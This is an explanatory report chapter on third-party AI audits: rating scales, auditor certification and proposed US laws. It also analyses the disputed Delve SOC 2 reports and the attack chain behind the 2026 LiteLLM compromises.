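Outside reviews have since become broader. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Earlier assessors could rarely examine internal use, and covering it goes beyond AAL-1. But the assessment window was only one month, and an AAL-2 audit takes several, so practice in 2026 probably falls between these two lowest levels.

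These reviews are also voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### When missing access decides the rating

A company can limit an audit's findings by restricting what the auditor sees. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rating scale that makes such restrictions visible.

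| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessors had too little access to judge the system |
| 2 | They had enough access, and the system falls short of basic expectations in the industry |
| 3 | The system meets the basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice |
| 4 | The system follows best practice |

The assessors interview people in different roles, from managers to users, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade 41 topics across five stages of the system's life as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for how the team worked and another for the result.

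A stage's weakest topic determines its rating. If the assessors can't grade a topic because they lack access, the stage gets a 1. A "lagging" topic means a 2, and a "basic" one means a 3. The stage gets a 4 only if every topic is at least "intermediate". The lowest-rated stage determines the overall rating.

Suppose the hiring tool's first four stages get ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 3, and the fifth gets a 4:

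| Stage | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem | 4 | All topics at least "intermediate" |
| Data | 4 | All topics at least "intermediate" |
| Modelling | 2 | The model misses the fairness goals that the team had set |
| Testing | 3 | The team compared the tool only with the recruiters' existing method |
| Deployment and monitoring | 4 | All topics at least "intermediate" |
| Overall | 2 | The modelling stage is the worst |

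An average would have been 3.4, which makes a tool that misses its own fairness goals sound rather good.

If the provider refuses to show its monitoring records, the last stage drops to 1, and so does the overall rating. The rule is sensible because nobody can vouch for a system they couldn't examine. But the overall rating no longer shows the known fairness problem, and a provider that expects a 2 might prefer a 1, since "inadequate access" sounds less damaging than failing the basics. Buyers should therefore read the stage ratings too. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow.

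Kim and colleagues tried their method on two systems. One was a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already shut down. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed the project partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people, including a user who wanted to know how the tool affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

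These findings are useful, and an assessment at the start might have stopped the first project before it cost much. But the researchers didn't collect data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they could assess how people said they had worked but couldn't verify the results. Both systems would presumably have received a 1 under the researchers' own rules.

The researchers also consulted six experts, who generally found the method sound, but one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, which the leading companies sell. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The consultancy PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

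### Untested methods and unlicensed assessors

Research on auditing whole systems is still young. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together. It compares these audits with checks in aviation, where failures in how parts worked together contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or discussed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than a third concerned general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses the METR reviews and everything else from the past two years.

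For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what the field should work on. Methods for assessing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The agenda calls for repeatable procedures that specify which documents to request, what to ask in interviews and how to choose samples. It also suggests having government teams test AI companies' defences by attacking them, using real intelligence about hostile states. Reliable tests don't yet exist for some attacks on AI, and the agenda suggests that auditors admit this.

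The paper's most valuable suggestion may be to test the audits themselves. Researchers would check whether different assessors reach the same verdict, whether the audits find real weaknesses, and whether companies with good results have fewer security incidents. Without such studies, a company could pay a million dollars for an audit whose results don't predict how secure it is. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose this, and the paper went through independent review at RAND, the research institute where several other authors work.

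Customers also need some way to tell a competent assessor from a bad one. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from an accountants' professional body, explains the government's options:

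| What the scheme would check | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessors, through professional certification or registration | Clients can see who is qualified, and assessors get a career path | AI changes quickly, and suitable courses and qualifications barely exist |
| A particular process, such as a bias audit | Consistent methods fairly soon | Costs could shut out small firms, and the rules may go out of date |
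| The whole firm, through accreditation | A recognised mark of competence and impartiality | There are few technical standards to judge firms against |

The law firm Burges Salmon says the government chose to begin with individuals and treats the other two options as longer-term goals. A consortium launched in June 2026 has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and define what skills assessors need and what information they need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The first certification scheme is likely to be for AI auditors.

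Even a skilled assessor can depend too much on a client. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting before Enron's accounting fraud came to light. They want an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

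### Should audits be compulsory?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for leading AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

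Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators might measure a risk without having a legal limit to compare it with.
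- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

American nuclear regulation offers a precedent for the last idea. Gekker and colleagues note that at least two government inspectors work full-time at each reactor site. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Legislators also struggle to keep up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

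David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On this view, established companies welcome strict rules because they can afford to comply and new competitors can't. The suspicion is fair, because Amodei runs one of the companies that could benefit.

The cost of the audits is a weak argument, though. Gekker and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a newcomer spends $200 million on training, a $1 million audit adds 0.5%. A small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model wouldn't need a frontier audit under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. The waiting period in Amodei's plan might even help newcomers, since it would delay the companies with the strongest models.

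Delays are a better reason to worry. There are few qualified auditors, and the largest companies could book most of their time. If the law required an audit or government approval before release, a start-up with a single product might run out of money while waiting, while a large company could keep selling its older models. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting deadlines for the assessors and limiting the requirement to the most capable models.

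Voluntary audits can also distort competition. A careful company pays for the audit, spends staff time on it and risks bad publicity, while a careless competitor avoids all this and releases its model sooner. Brundage and colleagues want wide participation partly for this reason.

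## The Delve allegations and the LiteLLM compromises

An outside audit protects customers only if the auditor examines the evidence before signing. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that auditors had skipped this step for hundreds of customers of Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. Delve denies the allegation. LiteLLM, which makes an AI gateway (software that connects applications to many language models), had used Delve. Attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM's package in March and again in October, but those attacks do not prove the allegations.

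### What a SOC 2 report contains

Most of the disputed reports are SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, for which a certified public accountant (CPA) examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The examination isn't specific to AI, but AI start-ups often need one before a large company will buy from them.

The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. They fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. A report can cover one category or all five. The company lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. The AICPA also supplies more detailed "points of focus", but a company's controls need not address every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and the auditor decide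 whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months. For the shop's refund agent, a Type I report could state that the approval rule was suitably designed on 31 March, while a Type II report could state that the rule worked from January to June, based on a sample of refunds.

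The company writes a description of its system and signs an assertion that it is accurate. The auditor must write the opinion and, in a Type II report, the account of the tests and their results. The Delve dispute is mainly about who wrote the auditor's parts and when.

AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is an attestation, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. There is no SOC 2 certificate, although many companies advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". The scope of the examination varies widely, although a badge would suggest that every company had passed the same one. A customer has to read the report to find out which controls the auditor tested and what opinion the auditor gave.

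### The allegations

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an anonymous email alleging that Delve had exposed their confidential audit reports through a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that human error had made public a document with links to draft reports, but that the claims about the audits were false.

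On 19 March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, published a long analysis of the leaked drafts. The anonymous author claims to work for a company that had used Delve, and says that employees of other customers helped. They make four main allegations about the reports:

- **Conclusions came first.** Some customers had not yet described their systems or signed anything, but their drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion.
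- **The results were identical.** All 259 Type II drafts had the same test procedures and conclusions.
- **The auditors changed nothing.** The final reports matched the drafts except for the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver illustrates this with two customers and says that it holds for the others in the spreadsheet.
- **Some evidence was fake.** Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings, and customers could accept them without holding a meeting. DeepDelver admits that their own company did this.

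DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 drafts for one sentence about software that scans devices and found it in 493. This is the most quoted figure, but it doesn't show that 493 reports were nearly identical, because reports can share a stock sentence and differ everywhere else. The sentence also comes from the description of the system, where standard wording matters less than in the auditor's results.

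The 259 Type II drafts are much stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, every one stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Some drafts were trials or duplicates, but even for 100 companies the chance would be about one in 38,000. Each draft also listed cyber insurance as a control but gave a result about security incidents, with the same word missing each time.

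This makes it very likely that the results came from a template rather than from observations of each company. But an auditor could have run the tests later and corrected the drafts, so comparing the drafts with the final reports matters more than how similar the drafts are to each other.

DeepDelver also found exceptions. In a different audit firm's report on the AI company Lovable, the tests and conclusions appeared to be specific to Lovable, although DeepDelver alleges that the system description and list of controls came from Delve's template. So even by DeepDelver's account, a company that used Delve may still have had an auditor that did some testing.

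### Delve's reply

Delve gives a different account in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it collects information from the customer, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. According to Delve, customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network, whose members also work with other compliance platforms.

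Delve says similar reports are to be expected because companies adopt standard controls and auditors provide the templates it uses. It denies supplying fake evidence, saying the board minutes and policies are starting points that customers must review and modify.

The argument about standardisation is partly fair, since an auditor can sensibly use the same words to describe two companies that both require a second login factor. But standard controls don't explain why 259 drafts would contain the same results about departing customers. Delve's reply doesn't explain why test results were already in the drafts. It might suggest that the auditors supplied the text, but the results would still have been written before the test.

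The explanation about templates is plausible for a blank form, but less so for minutes that record a discussion. The default text in the form DeepDelver reproduces lists topics such as reviewing the budget and leaves gaps for action items and the next meeting date. A company could honestly use it as an agenda, but if it files the text as the record of a meeting that never happened, it has fabricated evidence, whoever wrote the template. DeepDelver's company shares responsibility for that, since its own employee says it knew no meeting had taken place.

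In a second statement, Delve offered customers free re-audits by an independent auditor, free penetration tests and formal engagement letters from auditors, and promised clearer labels on its templates. An engagement letter shows only that a company hired an auditor. The re-audits are the most useful part of the offer, but they may not settle what happened before. If nobody kept records of last year's access reviews, a new auditor cannot establish that the reviews took place.

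Delve went further in early April, alleging that a "bad actor" had bought its service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign, as Observatorio Global UDLAP reported. Even if that is true, the stolen documents could still be genuine, and Kaushik's earlier email had acknowledged that draft reports were exposed. According to a summary of the April post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve was also rebuilding its network of auditors and had stopped all automation that interacted with audits.

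### What has been established

Both sides agree that draft reports leaked and that Delve used templates to produce drafts. Their main dispute is whether auditors independently tested the controls. The best evidence on this would be the auditors' working papers. If they show which records the auditor examined for each customer, with dates before the opinion, Delve would be right on this point.

The AICPA has announced that it is "looking into allegations published anonymously" about a compliance vendor it does not name. It says it will act against its members if it finds that they ignored professional standards, lacked a licence or were not enrolled in peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work. The announcement contains no findings against Delve or any auditor.

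The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* also says that examinations do not meet professional standards if they aren't designed around each client's risks and so have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The article does not mention Delve, but the final reports that DeepDelver describes would probably not meet these standards, if the description is accurate.

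Delve parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to Infinity Compliance. Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* says a reporter contacted the 11 customers named in the original post, and none of the handful who replied stood by Delve. These reactions show that Delve lost support, but they don't confirm the allegations, because customers and investors may leave over bad publicity alone.

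Lawsuits need to be read with similar care. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* refers to "fraudulent audits" in its account of a class action filed against the company Mercor on 1 April. The complaint alleges that Mercor did not encrypt data or require a second login factor. These are the plaintiffs' claims about Mercor's security, and even a ruling against Mercor would not necessarily establish anything about Delve.

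### Where the chain would have broken

A SOC 2 report should rest on an evidence linkage from each criterion to the auditor's verdict. The allegations, if true, would break it in several places:

| Step | What should happen | What DeepDelver alleges | What Delve replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing controls | The company and its advisers fit them to its risks | Customers all got the same program | Standard controls are normal |
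| Collecting evidence | The company supplies records of real events | Customers accepted ready-made records | Templates are only starting points |
| Testing | The auditor designs and performs the tests | The results were in the draft beforehand | Licensed auditors tested independently |
| Giving an opinion | The auditor judges the results | Auditors signed Delve's text | Only auditors issue opinions |
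| Telling customers | The company publishes what is true | Web pages listed controls before any work began | No answer in its first two statements |

The third row matters most. An auditor who did the tests properly could have discovered that the board minutes were fake, for example by interviewing a director, and could have added tests for risks that the standard controls missed. If nobody did the tests, nothing later would have corrected either problem, and the opinion would be worthless even for a company that happened to be secure.

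The alleged arrangement would also have given Delve influence over the work of auditors who were supposed to judge its customers. ISO's rules for AI certifiers forbid a similar mix of advising and judging. American accountants also have independence rules, and the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. For example, a software vendor might set the auditor's fee, impose a deadline or supply most of the auditor's clients.

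### What a reader could have checked

The AICPA's members had warned about such reports before the allegations appeared. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some vendors' reports, "You just know it's a template." He named no vendor, and his firm competes with cheap auditors. But comparing five reports from the same source, as he suggested, is a good test.

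Most customers can't do this, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a customer usually receives only its own supplier's. A careful reader of a single report could still have noticed some of the problems DeepDelver describes:

- **The scope doesn't match the tests.** DeepDelver alleges that Type II reports from Delve's usual auditor claimed to cover all five categories but contained tests only for security.
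- **The result doesn't match the control.** A result about security incidents does not show whether a company has insurance.
- **The description contains untested claims.** If a supplier says that staff connect through a private network, the reader can check whether the auditor tested it.
- **The underlying record is missing.** A customer can ask for the penetration-test report. DeepDelver says their company had only run an automated scan, so it could not have supplied one.

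A low price can also be a warning sign. DeepDelver says that Delve lowered its offer for SOC 2 preparation from $15,000 to $6,000, including another security certification and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid only $30 an hour for the testing.

These checks take little effort, but many buyers apparently don't make them. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never looked at the report, while others asked for proof and held up the sale. DeepDelver's company lost several deals because of these stricter buyers, who treated the report as buyers should treat any attestation.

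Peer review is a slower check, since firms in the AICPA's programme are reviewed once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 file may not realise that hundreds of others have the same results. The new guidance therefore suggests comparing several reports, often about five, when a firm's deadlines look unrealistic or there are other signs of risk. The AICPA has also proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*, but better criteria won't help if the auditor doesn't test anything.

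### The two LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM had used Delve for security compliance. After attackers got malware into its software package in March 2026, LiteLLM changed its compliance provider. Gateways like LiteLLM are attractive targets because users give them the API keys for their paid language model accounts.

The second compromise is better documented. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled the master key.

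On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the system, found a token with full owner permissions on LiteLLM's code repositories, and used that token to obtain more credentials. On 21 October, at about 11:40 UTC, the attacker published a malicious release, version 1.107.0. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had frozen or removed all the affected downloads by 14:20.

LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office, which could have made the attack harder. The company had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' credentials. Wang points out, though, that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

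An auditor could have looked for evidence on each of these weaknesses:

| Weakness | Evidence that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Nobody cancelled the exposed key | The incident record, compared with a list of active keys |
| The agent system held the owner's token | An export of the system's permissions |
| The company relaxed its approval rule | The decision to relax it, with a reason and an end date |

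OWASP's requirement to replace an agent's credentials on a "defined schedule" would have dealt with the first weakness only if the company had chosen a short interval. A 90-day schedule would have made the published key useless by late August, well before the attack.

Even a good auditor could have missed all three. If the company had 200 incident records and the auditor sampled 25 at random, the chance of picking the one about the master key would be 12.5%. The agent system was experimental, so the company might have left it out of the report's scope. The relaxed rule was only days old, so an audit that ended in September could not have covered it.

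### Does a breach prove that the report was false?

The October compromise can't show that a report LiteLLM obtained through Delve before changing provider was false. A SOC 2 report covers a date or period that has already ended. LiteLLM published the key on 27 May, about two months after the March attack, so even an auditor who tested every control perfectly in 2025 could not have found it.

It is unclear which attestations LiteLLM held in October. Changing provider doesn't by itself produce a new report. LiteLLM may have completed a three-month observation period and a fresh audit between April and October. Customers can ask for the report in force on 21 October and check who the auditor was, what period it covered and whether the agent system was in scope.

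The March compromise could be relevant to an earlier report, but it does not by itself prove that report false. Someone would have to show that a specific control the auditor described as working was not working during the period covered. If the attackers got in through something outside the report's scope, every statement in the report could still be true.

A breach can be weak evidence against an audit, since companies that neglect security presumably suffer more breaches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of companies in a group have sham reports, and that 10% of these suffer a breach in a year, compared with 5% of the others. One third of the breached companies would then have sham reports. A breach is therefore a good reason to examine a company's report more closely, but two thirds of the breached companies would have had proper audits.

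DeepDelver's claims about their own company would be far better evidence if documents confirmed them. DeepDelver says that the company's Type II report recorded the auditor inspecting evidence of daily backups, but that the company made no daily backups. The company's backup settings and the auditor's working papers could show whether that is true. If it is, the auditor's statement was false when the auditor signed it, even if no attacker ever accessed the company's data.
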